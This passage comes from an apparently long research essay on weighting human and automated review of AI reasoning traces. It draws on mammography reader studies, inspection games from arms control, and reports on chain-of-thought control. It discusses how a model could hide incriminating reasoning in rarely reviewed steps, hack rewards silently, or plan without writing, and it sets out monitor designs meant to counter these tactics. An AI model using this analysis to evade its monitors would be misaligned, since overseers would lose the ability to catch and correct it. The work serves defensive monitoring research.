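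The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 3,150 words. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, one trace takes about 13 minutes to read. Suppose software marks a fifth of the sentences, spread evenly through the trace. The last column of the table applies the reading times to the earlier example, where a monitor sent people 90 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms from a million traces.

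| What the reviewer reads | Sentences | Minutes per trace | Hours for 1,090 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked steps alone | 29 | 2.6 | 48 |
| Marked steps and one sentence on each side | 87 | 7.9 | 144 |
| Marked steps and two sentences on each side | 144 | 13.1 | 239 |

As with an automated monitor, the need for context can use up the whole saving.

Checking is also slower than reading. In an experiment reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), people took about 65 seconds to check a plain-text solution of four to seven steps, or roughly 12 seconds per step. At that pace, checking a 144-step trace would take nearly half an hour.

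### People reading reasoning traces

Nobody appears to have given people traces with the pivotal steps marked and asked them to find misbehaviour. Most of the closest experiments use short solutions to easy problems.

The nine experienced users surveyed in *When the Chain Breaks* wanted something like these marks. They described long traces as overwhelming and asked for shorter ones with the assumptions and turning points highlighted. They also looked in different places. One started with the model's plan, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

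Marking the influential steps would add little if readers could already spot them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with 80 people. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite one later sentence. Participants had to choose which of four sentences had changed the later sentence's meaning when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

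Some of the right answers were odd, though. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", even though another option restated the problem, including the 60 metres. A safety reviewer could overlook the "Hmm" sentence without missing anything.

People did better when the question was about the final answer. *GPO* (2025) describes a training method that identifies critical steps. In its user study, 50 students chose the most critical of four steps from each of five traces. They agreed with the method 44% to 88% of the time, depending on the trace. But the other three options were random steps, which made the test fairly easy.

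Without such options, readers often disagree with each other. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people which step led most directly to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.37 depending on the format of the reasoning, even though the traces averaged fewer than four steps. Marks could therefore give reviewers information they don't reliably get from the text.

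Whether marks help people catch errors is less clear. Zhou and colleagues had 125 students each check ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text and judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Another saw one step at a time, with a summary of the problem and colours linking each quantity to it, and judged 80.6% correctly. The second group also found the wrong step more often (79% against 66%), but was not significantly faster.

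The interface changed several things at once, so the colours may not explain the gain. Nine of the ten solutions also contained an error, so a reviewer who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to reviewing traces when most of them are benign.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and got a more worrying result. In the study, 63 students had up to two minutes to check each answer, and some saw highlights on the facts the answer took from the question. The highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47 and raised the share of right answers students accepted from 79% to 84%. But the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72% to 55%. The highlights seem to have made wrong answers look well supported.

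The researchers note that most answers are right in practice, so highlights could still improve overall accuracy. But reviewers looking for rare failures would miss more of them. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, highlights would reduce false alarms from about 200 to 150 and errors caught from 36 to 27.

Marks may work better if they lead to something the reviewer can check. *HANSEL* (2026) reports that people verifying web agents' answers reached correct verdicts faster when they had interactive evidence. The timing comparison includes only the 88 trials with correct verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the evidence prevented mistakes.

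Reviewers' preferences don't establish which format helps them find errors. Lim and colleagues' participants slightly preferred reasoning with an explicit plan to a plain chain of thought, but they located 95.5% of planted errors in the plain version and 57% in the planned one. They also raised fewer false alarms with the plain version (8% against 19%). Each of these figures comes from fewer than 50 judgements.

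### Marks on mammograms

Medical imaging has a much longer record of people reviewing marked material. It is only an analogy, but the experiments are larger and some took place in real clinics. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for a radiologist to inspect.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to look for cancers and showed them 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20, and left 20 unmarked. The students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct and the most when there was no mark.

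Software that marks suspected cancers can make people more likely to miss the cancers it doesn't mark. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the marks missed more of these unmarked cancers than people who saw no marks. One explanation, from *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, is that people search the marked areas first and the rest less thoroughly.

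Patterson and Kunar also replaced the marks with a message beside the image, such as "Cancer Present", and people still relied on the message too much. So over-reliance doesn't depend on a bright box that draws the eye, and a score printed beside a trace might cause it too.

Experienced radiologists are also susceptible. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and read them again at least six weeks later with an AI system's marks and scores. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists correctly cleared 86% of healthy women, up from 67%, but detected 75% of cancers, down from 81%. They found 16 cancers they had missed the first time and missed 39 they had found. The system's threshold was set for ordinary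 screening, where cancer is rare, and seeing its results moved the radiologists towards that stricter standard.

In German breast screening, by contrast, AI support was associated with better detection. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared readings with and without it for 461,818 women. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they didn't. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way.

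It probably helped that the radiologist read the mammogram before seeing any marks. If they judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed them where to look again. The 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. But a randomised Swedish trial of AI-supported reading had a similar result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading. Kunar's second experiment also supports showing marks late, because participants missed fewer cancers when they judged the image before seeing the marks, and their false alarms didn't increase.

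This is a problem for the proposal, because a reviewer who reads the whole trace before seeing the marks saves no time. The time savings in the German study came from a different feature that tagged about 59% of the examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the rest, and still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations. On this evidence, the safest way to save reviewers' time is to choose which traces need a careful reading, and to use marks within a trace as a check after that reading.

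### Rare cases are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

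Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the cases in that work then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew this session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but they are unlikely to have tried harder in it than with patients.

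Misbehaviour is much rarer than this in the traces a monitor reads, but not in the ones it flags. In the earlier example, 90 of 1,090 flagged traces were real cases, or about 8%. If reviewers missed 16% of them, they would catch 76. If a more sensitive monitor flagged 97 of the 100 real cases but also 10,000 innocent traces, only about 1% of flagged traces would be real. If reviewers missed 30% of those, they would catch 68, and they would have over nine times as much to read. These miss rates were measured on images and may not carry over to text, but making the monitor more sensitive could reduce the number of real cases that the monitor and reviewers catch together.

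### When marks are useful

Let *b* be the share of incriminating steps that the software marks. Let *m*₀ be the reviewer's miss rate without marks, *m*₁ the miss rate for marked evidence, and *m*₂ the miss rate for unmarked evidence when other steps have marks. If each misbehaving trace contains one incriminating step, marks reduce misses when

*b m*₁ + (1 − *b*) *m*₂ < *m*₀.

In an invented example, reviewers miss 30% of the evidence when no steps are marked. When some are marked, they miss 10% of the evidence in marked steps and 50% of the evidence in unmarked steps. Marks then help if they cover more than half of the evidence. In the earlier 100-step example, the pivotal steps held 80% of the evidence, so marking exactly those steps would lower the miss rate from 30% to 18%. The imperfect probe flagged steps that held 68% of the evidence, and marking those would give a miss rate of 23%.

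A reviewer who sees only the marked steps misses all the unmarked evidence, so *m*₂ is 100%. With the probe, the miss rate rises to 39%, which is worse than having no marks. Showing only the marked steps may still be better if reviewers are very short of time. If they can read only a fifth of the flagged traces in full, they would catch 14% of the real cases. In the same time, they could read the marked steps of every flagged trace and catch 61%. If they also read one sentence on each side of each marked step, they would get through only a third of the traces and catch at least 20%.

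Text differs from images in ways that could change these rates. A radiologist can take in an entire mammogram at a glance, while a reviewer who skips a sentence doesn't see it at all, so *m*₂ may be higher for traces. Evidence in a trace can also depend on two distant sentences, or disappear when the model later rejects an idea. Marks on a mammogram predict cancer, while marks for influential steps often fall on harmless ones, such as deciding to convert a number to decimal. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong there may start to ignore the marks. The mammography results therefore apply more directly to marks for suspicious steps than to marks for influential ones.

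Reviewers should sometimes receive unmarked passages, and whole traces with the marks removed. Otherwise the developer can't learn how much evidence the marks leave out. Knowing that the marks are incomplete may make reviewers more careful. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied on software less when researchers described it as more fallible. Random review would also make it harder for a strategic model to put bad reasoning where reviewers won't check it.

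### Planted test cases

Missed misbehaviour may never be discovered, unlike a radiologist's miss, which may be discovered when the patient falls ill. The developer can still measure how often reviewers miss things by planting traces with known misbehaviour in their ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airports routinely insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Regulators in many countries require this. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, and planted traces could too.

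Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in known targets and told people afterwards whether they had been right. The benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of target planted often. A developer would therefore need to plant several kinds of misbehaviour, with the evidence sometimes in marked steps and sometimes outside them.

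With 100 planted traces of each sort and a true miss rate of 30%, each measured miss rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Adding all 200 to the 1,090 flagged traces would give reviewers 18% more traces to read and raise the share of real or planted cases from 8% to 22%. Reviewers would probably miss a smaller share of cases when cases were more common, so the measured miss rate would be valid only while the developer kept planting them at that rate. Planting one case in every 50 traces would raise the share only to about 10%, but reviewers would have to read 10,000 traces to produce the same 200 results.

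## Bad reasoning placed where review is light

All the calculations so far assume that evidence of misbehaviour appears in the same places regardless of which steps the developer reviews. But a model that knew review was concentrated on its influential steps could keep incriminating reasoning out of them. No published study appears to show a model doing this, so we have to estimate the size of the danger from theory and its likelihood from tests of how well models control what they write.

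Arms-control researchers faced the same problem in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The other side can tamper with the items beforehand to make a violation harder to detect. The sampling methods described earlier don't account for an opponent, so Dresher modelled the problem as a game.

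### The inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether an inspectee is meeting an obligation that the inspectee may gain from breaking. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspectee to act legally. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in Wald's sequential test, the guilty party in an inspection game can influence the evidence.

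Here the developer is the inspector and the model is the inspectee. The developer gives each of the 100 steps in a trace an inspection probability, and the monitor can read 40 steps on average. The model is given these probabilities but not the list of steps the monitor will read, and it puts its incriminating reasoning in one step of its choice. If the monitor reads that step, it recognises the evidence, the developer prevents the harm, and both sides get zero. If the monitor doesn't read it, the model gains 1 and the developer loses 1. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since the model is trying to do harm, has the inspection policy and can write anything at any step.

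The model will put its bad reasoning in the step with the lowest inspection probability. The 100 probabilities add up to 40, so the lowest can't be more than 40%, and it reaches 40% only if they are all equal. The developer therefore does best in the worst case by inspecting every step with the same probability. Reviewing pivotal steps more means reviewing other steps less, and the model will put its bad reasoning in those. To guarantee an 80% detection rate, the developer has to read 80 steps, the same number as with uniform sampling, so weighting by influence doesn't reduce the amount of review needed.

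This conclusion holds only if the steps are equally easy to judge. Suppose the monitor recognises evidence in an ordinary step half as often as in a pivotal one. To make detection equally likely in both, the developer has to read ordinary steps at twice the rate, which on the same budget means reading 44% of ordinary steps and 22% of pivotal ones. The guaranteed detection rate falls to 22%, and the developer reads a larger share of ordinary steps than pivotal ones, which is the reverse of the proposal.

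In Dresher's own game, the inspector has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods, and the inspectee can count the inspector's visits before deciding when to act. Von Stengel (2014) shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* that if getting caught ends the game but carries no other penalty, the best schedule makes every set of *m* periods equally likely to be chosen. Each period is then inspected with probability *m*/*n*, which is again 40% for 40 inspections over 100 periods.

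A penalty for being caught changes the best timing of inspections. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty as large as the gain from cheating, the best schedule inspects each of the first two periods with probability 25% and the last with probability 50%. An inspectee who waits until the last period knows whether the inspection has already been used, and can stay honest if it hasn't. Waiting therefore carries no risk, so the inspector makes it less profitable by saving the inspection for the last period more often.

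A model would be in the same position if it could tell when the monitor had read something, for instance because a review delayed its next action. A developer can avoid the problem by making a separate random draw for each step, so that the model can't use past reviews to predict future ones. The budget then holds on average over many traces instead of exactly in each one. If the monitor doesn't need to stop actions as they happen, the developer can also choose which steps to read after the trace is finished.

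Arms inspectors would rather prevent violations than catch them. Suppose a detected violation costs the inspectee *b* and an undetected one gains it 1. With inspection probability *p*, a violation is worth (1 − *p*) − *pb* on average, so it doesn't pay if

*b* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*.

To deter a violation, the penalty has to be 1.5 times the gain at an inspection probability of 40%, three times at 25%, and 99 times at 1%. Only the lowest probability in the trace counts, because that is where the inspectee would violate. The inspectee also has to believe the schedule. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance and announces it, the inspectee acts legally for as long as inspections remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment. A developer could therefore publish its inspection probabilities and keep only the draws secret. But deterrence works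 only on an inspectee that minds getting caught, and nobody knows whether retraining or withdrawal would deter a model.

### What a floor costs

Some misbehaving models will not choose their words with the monitor in mind. In these ordinary cases, the location of the evidence doesn't depend on how closely the monitor reads each step. In the earlier 100-step trace, the 20 pivotal steps contain the evidence in 80% of ordinary cases. In a strategic case, the model puts its evidence in one of the other 80 steps, called light steps, because the monitor reads those less.

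With a budget of 40, the developer can read all 20 pivotal steps and a random 25% of the light ones. This catches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of ordinary cases but only 25% of strategic ones. Uniform review catches 40% of both. The developer can also choose an inspection floor between 25% and 40% and spend the rest of the budget on pivotal steps:

| Inspection floor | Pivotal steps read | Ordinary cases caught | Strategic cases caught |
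|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 85% | 25% |
| 30% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| 35% | 60% | 55% | 35% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Each extra percentage point on the floor catches one more strategic case in a hundred and three fewer ordinary ones. If *s* is the share of cases that are strategic, full weighting catches more in total when

0.85(1 − *s*) + 0.25*s* > 0.40,

which is true as long as *s* is below 75%. Above 75%, uniform review is better. The floors in the middle are never best if the developer knows *s*, though they are a reasonable hedge if it doesn't.

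Counting every case equally may overstate the benefit of weighting, because a model that plans around its monitor is probably also planning something worse. If a missed strategic case does ten times as much harm as a missed ordinary one, weighting is the better choice only when fewer than 23% of cases are strategic.

A developer who worries only about ordinary cases would set a much lower floor. With a floor of 5%, the monitor reads 24 steps instead of 40 and still catches 81% of ordinary cases. Raising the floor to 25% makes the monitor read two thirds more steps. This increases ordinary detection by only four percentage points, but it increases strategic detection from 5% to 25%. A floor therefore mostly protects against strategic placement, and it requires extra reading on every innocent trace.

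How much review the lightly reviewed steps need depends on whether the misbehaviour repeats. In von Stengel's model, the game ends as soon as the inspector catches a violation, since a known violator can expect much tighter surveillance. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a developer who catches one copy can search the traces of the others. If a model repeatedly hides the same kind of misbehaviour in lightly reviewed steps, a floor *f* lets through (1 − *f*)/*f* cases on average before the first detection. That is 1.5 cases at 40%, three at 25% and 19 at 5%. Nineteen undetected cases of cheating on coding tasks might be tolerable. But even one undetected attempt by a model to copy itself out of the company's computers might be too many, in which case only the chance of catching the first attempt matters.

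### Influence as a limit on harm

A good reply to the worst-case argument is that a step with little influence may not be able to do much harm. The game assumed that a step can do equal harm wherever it is. Suppose instead that we define light steps as those that raise the chance of the harm by at most 30 percentage points. If an unread pivotal step can cause a harm of 1, an unread light step can then add at most 0.3. Game theorists call problems like this, in which a defender has targets of unequal value, security games.

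Let *P* be the inspection probability of pivotal steps, *f* that of light steps and *h* the most harm a light step can do. The model chooses whichever kind of step has the higher expected harm, so the developer should make the two equal:

1 − *P* = *h*(1 − *f*), with 20*P* + 80*f* = 40.

For *h* = 0.3, the solution is to read 79% of pivotal steps and 30% of light ones. The worst-case expected harm is then 0.21, compared with 0.60 under uniform review. The same calculation for other limits gives:

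| Most harm a light step can do | Pivotal steps read | Light steps read | Worst-case expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 61% | 35% | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 27% | 0.07 |

Even a weak limit makes weighting worthwhile. Reading every pivotal step and a quarter of the light ones leaves a worst-case harm of 0.75*h*, which is lower than under uniform review whenever *h* is below 0.8. Most developers would probably prefer this simpler policy to the optimal one, because at *h* = 0.3 its worst-case harm is 0.225, barely above the optimum, and it catches 85% of ordinary cases, compared with 69% for the optimal policy.

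The argument is strongest if the developer measures influence on the misbehaviour itself. If a model then moves the decision to misbehave into another sentence, that sentence becomes pivotal because it now makes the harm likely. The model can more easily move sentences that reveal the decision without causing it, such as a statement of motive. In practice, the developer would rely on a predictor trained on earlier cases, which might not detect that the influential step had moved.

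Weighting steps by their influence on the answer to the visible task doesn't work against a model with a hidden aim, as the example of the agent that thought of deleting failing tests showed. A ranking by influence on success would label that step light, although it can do the full harm of 1. A developer who followed the policy for *h* = 0.3 would then face a worst case of 0.70, worse than the 0.60 of uniform review. Existing probes for important steps therefore can't supply this limit on harm.

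The limit also applies to one step at a time. If influence is the advantage, measured on the harm, the advantages of all the steps in a trace add up exactly:

*P*(harm | whole trace) = *P*(harm | prompt) + Σ advantageᵢ.

A model's chance of doing harm can rise from 1% to 95% in one pivotal step, or in 80 light steps of about 1.2 percentage points each, much as unmentioned hints shift an answer gradually. If the chance was already 95% before the model wrote anything, no step has to add much. A developer who wants to rely on the limit needs to check the combined influence of the light steps as well as the influence of each one.

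### Plans spread over several steps

A monitor may also need to see several steps together to recognise a plan, as in the agent incidents that OpenAI reported. Suppose it must read all five steps of a plan, and all five are lightly reviewed. If each step is sampled independently at the 25% floor, the monitor has about a 0.1% chance (0.25⁵) of reading all five. Uniform review at 40% raises that chance only to about 1%.

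By comparison, if each of the five steps were incriminating on its own, the 25% floor would catch the plan 76% of the time. The chance of catching a plan therefore depends far more on what the monitor needs to see at once than on how many sentences the plan takes.

The developer can fix most of this without increasing the amount of reading. The monitor can read every step in a randomly chosen quarter of the traces and only the pivotal steps in the rest, instead of reading a quarter of the light steps in every trace. The average is still 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40 steps per trace. The policy still catches 85% of ordinary cases and 25% of strategic cases with one incriminating step, but it now catches 25% of the five-step plans instead of 0.1%. The monitor also doesn't have to read extra neighbouring sentences to understand the light steps it samples, because it reads the whole trace.

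Arms-control theory has a general version of this choice. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, motivated by the International Atomic Energy Agency's role in nuclear non-proliferation, considers an inspector with limited resources and two inspectees. The best allocation depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. If each extra unit of effort adds more than the last (a convex curve), the inspector should choose one inspectee at random and concentrate on it. If each extra unit adds less (a concave curve), the inspector should divide the effort between the two.

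The two-inspectee result also applies to traces. If the monitor needs all five steps of a plan to detect it, reading a fraction *x* of the light steps detects the plan with probability *x*⁵. This function is convex, so the developer should read some traces completely. If a trace contains three light sentences that are each incriminating alone, the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − *x*)³, which is concave, so the developer should spread the reading out. At 25%, spreading the reading out would catch 58% of these traces, while reading whole traces would catch only 25%. A developer who doesn't know which case to expect could divide the floor between the two methods. With half assigned to each, the developer would still read about one in eight of the five-step plans completely.

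Violations also build on each other in von Stengel's paper, where the inspectee may steal nuclear material several times and gains most from the last theft, which completes a bomb. The inspector usually doesn't know how many thefts have already succeeded, but doesn't need to if the penalty for each attempt is proportional to what that attempt would have gained. The best schedule then depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. This result is helpful for a developer, who similarly doesn't know how much of a plan the monitor has already missed. However, the model assumes that an inspector who is present always recognises a theft, and that assumption fails when a plan makes sense only as a whole.

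### How well models control what they write

To place bad reasoning strategically, a model would need to identify which steps get little review and confine that reasoning to them. The activation probes described earlier show that models carry some information about which steps are important. No evidence shows that they can use this information to choose where to put their reasoning.

The closest measurements are of how often models follow instructions about their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as a rule about its wording or format. Across 13 reasoning models, the rate at which the reasoning complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models had usually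 understood the instruction, and they often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it but still did not comply.

Larger open models did somewhat better than smaller ones, though the gain shrank as size increased. Longer reasoning made control worse. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would improve compliance, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

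These figures are encouraging for weighted review. Suppose every misbehaving model tried to keep its evidence in lightly reviewed steps and succeeded 15.4% of the time, and that the evidence was otherwise distributed as in ordinary cases. Reading all pivotal steps and 25% of the rest would catch 76% of these models, compared with 40% for uniform review. Uniform review would do as well only if the success rate rose to 75%. But following a formatting rule for an entire trace may be harder or easier than keeping one idea out of certain sentences. OpenAI also warns that an ideal test would use models that pursue misaligned goals on their own.

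The models tested were also not the best at controlling their chain of thought. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the benchmark existed, does this better than any model current in October 2026.

Models also have more trouble controlling their reasoning the longer they have to do it. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's December report. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested models only under explicit instructions, and gave no figures for how often they leave content out in actual use.

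Selective review loses part of this advantage. Suppose each sentence a model writes has an independent 3% chance of letting something slip. Over 100 sentences, a monitor that reads everything catches at least one slip 95% of the time. A monitor that reads only the 20 pivotal steps does so 46% of the time, and one that reads 40 steps does so 70% of the time, whichever 40 they are. The loss is smaller in very long traces, because even a fifth of the text contains many chances to slip.

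It is uncertain whether this weakness will last, and the evidence on training is mixed. In the March study, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the control score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by more than a factor of ten, whereas OpenAI described an increase in November. The effect presumably depends on what the training rewards. OpenAI says it doesn't understand why control was so low in the first place.

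Training can also move or remove evidence without any scheming by the model. Cheng quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, a small run that was not part of a production model, in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning and put pressure on it. During training, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 26% more common in the solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

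If more than a third of hacks go unmentioned in the trace, a monitor that relies on such mentions can catch at most about 64% of them, even if it reads everything. Selective review adds a further risk if a developer penalises models for what the monitor flags. Because the monitor mainly reads pivotal steps, most of the training pressure would fall on those steps, and evidence of hacking would tend to remain in the steps it seldom reads. The model's bad reasoning would end up where a strategic model would hide it, even though the model didn't know that a monitor existed. The safest course is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

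### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Where a model places bad reasoning matters less if it doesn't have to write that reasoning down. Models still have to write out long reasoning, but they can now do much more without writing. The AI Security Institute measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

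A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 benchmarks, including puzzles, coding and science, to find the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. For Astra, that length is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The same researchers had previously predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

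The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite was too easy to show its limit. To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the short-answer tasks, this assumption lowers the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. These figures are for tasks that the model gets right only half the time, and for an 80% success rate the estimate is one to two minutes. A model planning something risky without writing out its reasoning would have to accept frequent mistakes or keep the plan short, and nobody knows whether skill at puzzles and mathematics carries over to planning.

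The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link between better base models and unwritten reasoning. Developers want better base models for many reasons, so they are unlikely to give them up to keep reasoning visible. OpenAI treats a model's unwritten reasoning and its control over its written reasoning as imperfect proxies for how hard it will be to monitor.

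Direct measurements also show monitorability declining. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI Security Institute, says that some of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening faster than the institute had expected, although it had warned in May that a decline was likely. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They describe readable reasoning as a property that current models happen to have and may lose.

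For a developer who uses an inspection floor, the practical effect is that misbehaviour leaves fewer written sentences to find. Suppose a plan still needs a certain number of written sentences, that all of them fall in light steps, and that each is recognisable alone. If the monitor always reads the 20 pivotal steps, the floor it needs for a 90% detection rate is:

| Sentences the plan needs | Floor for 90% detection | Steps read out of 100 |
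|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 29 |
| 5 | 37% | 50 |
| 3 | 54% | 63 |
| 1 | 90% | 92 |

If a model has to write out 20 sentences of its plan, a developer can monitor it with little reading, even if the model hides all 20 in steps that get light review. As models do more of their planning without writing it down, the developer has to read more of each trace to catch the same share of plans. The extra training that Anwar and colleagues propose could slow this down, but it would make traces longer. Once a plan needs only one written sentence, selective review saves 8% of the reading, so a developer might as well read the whole trace.
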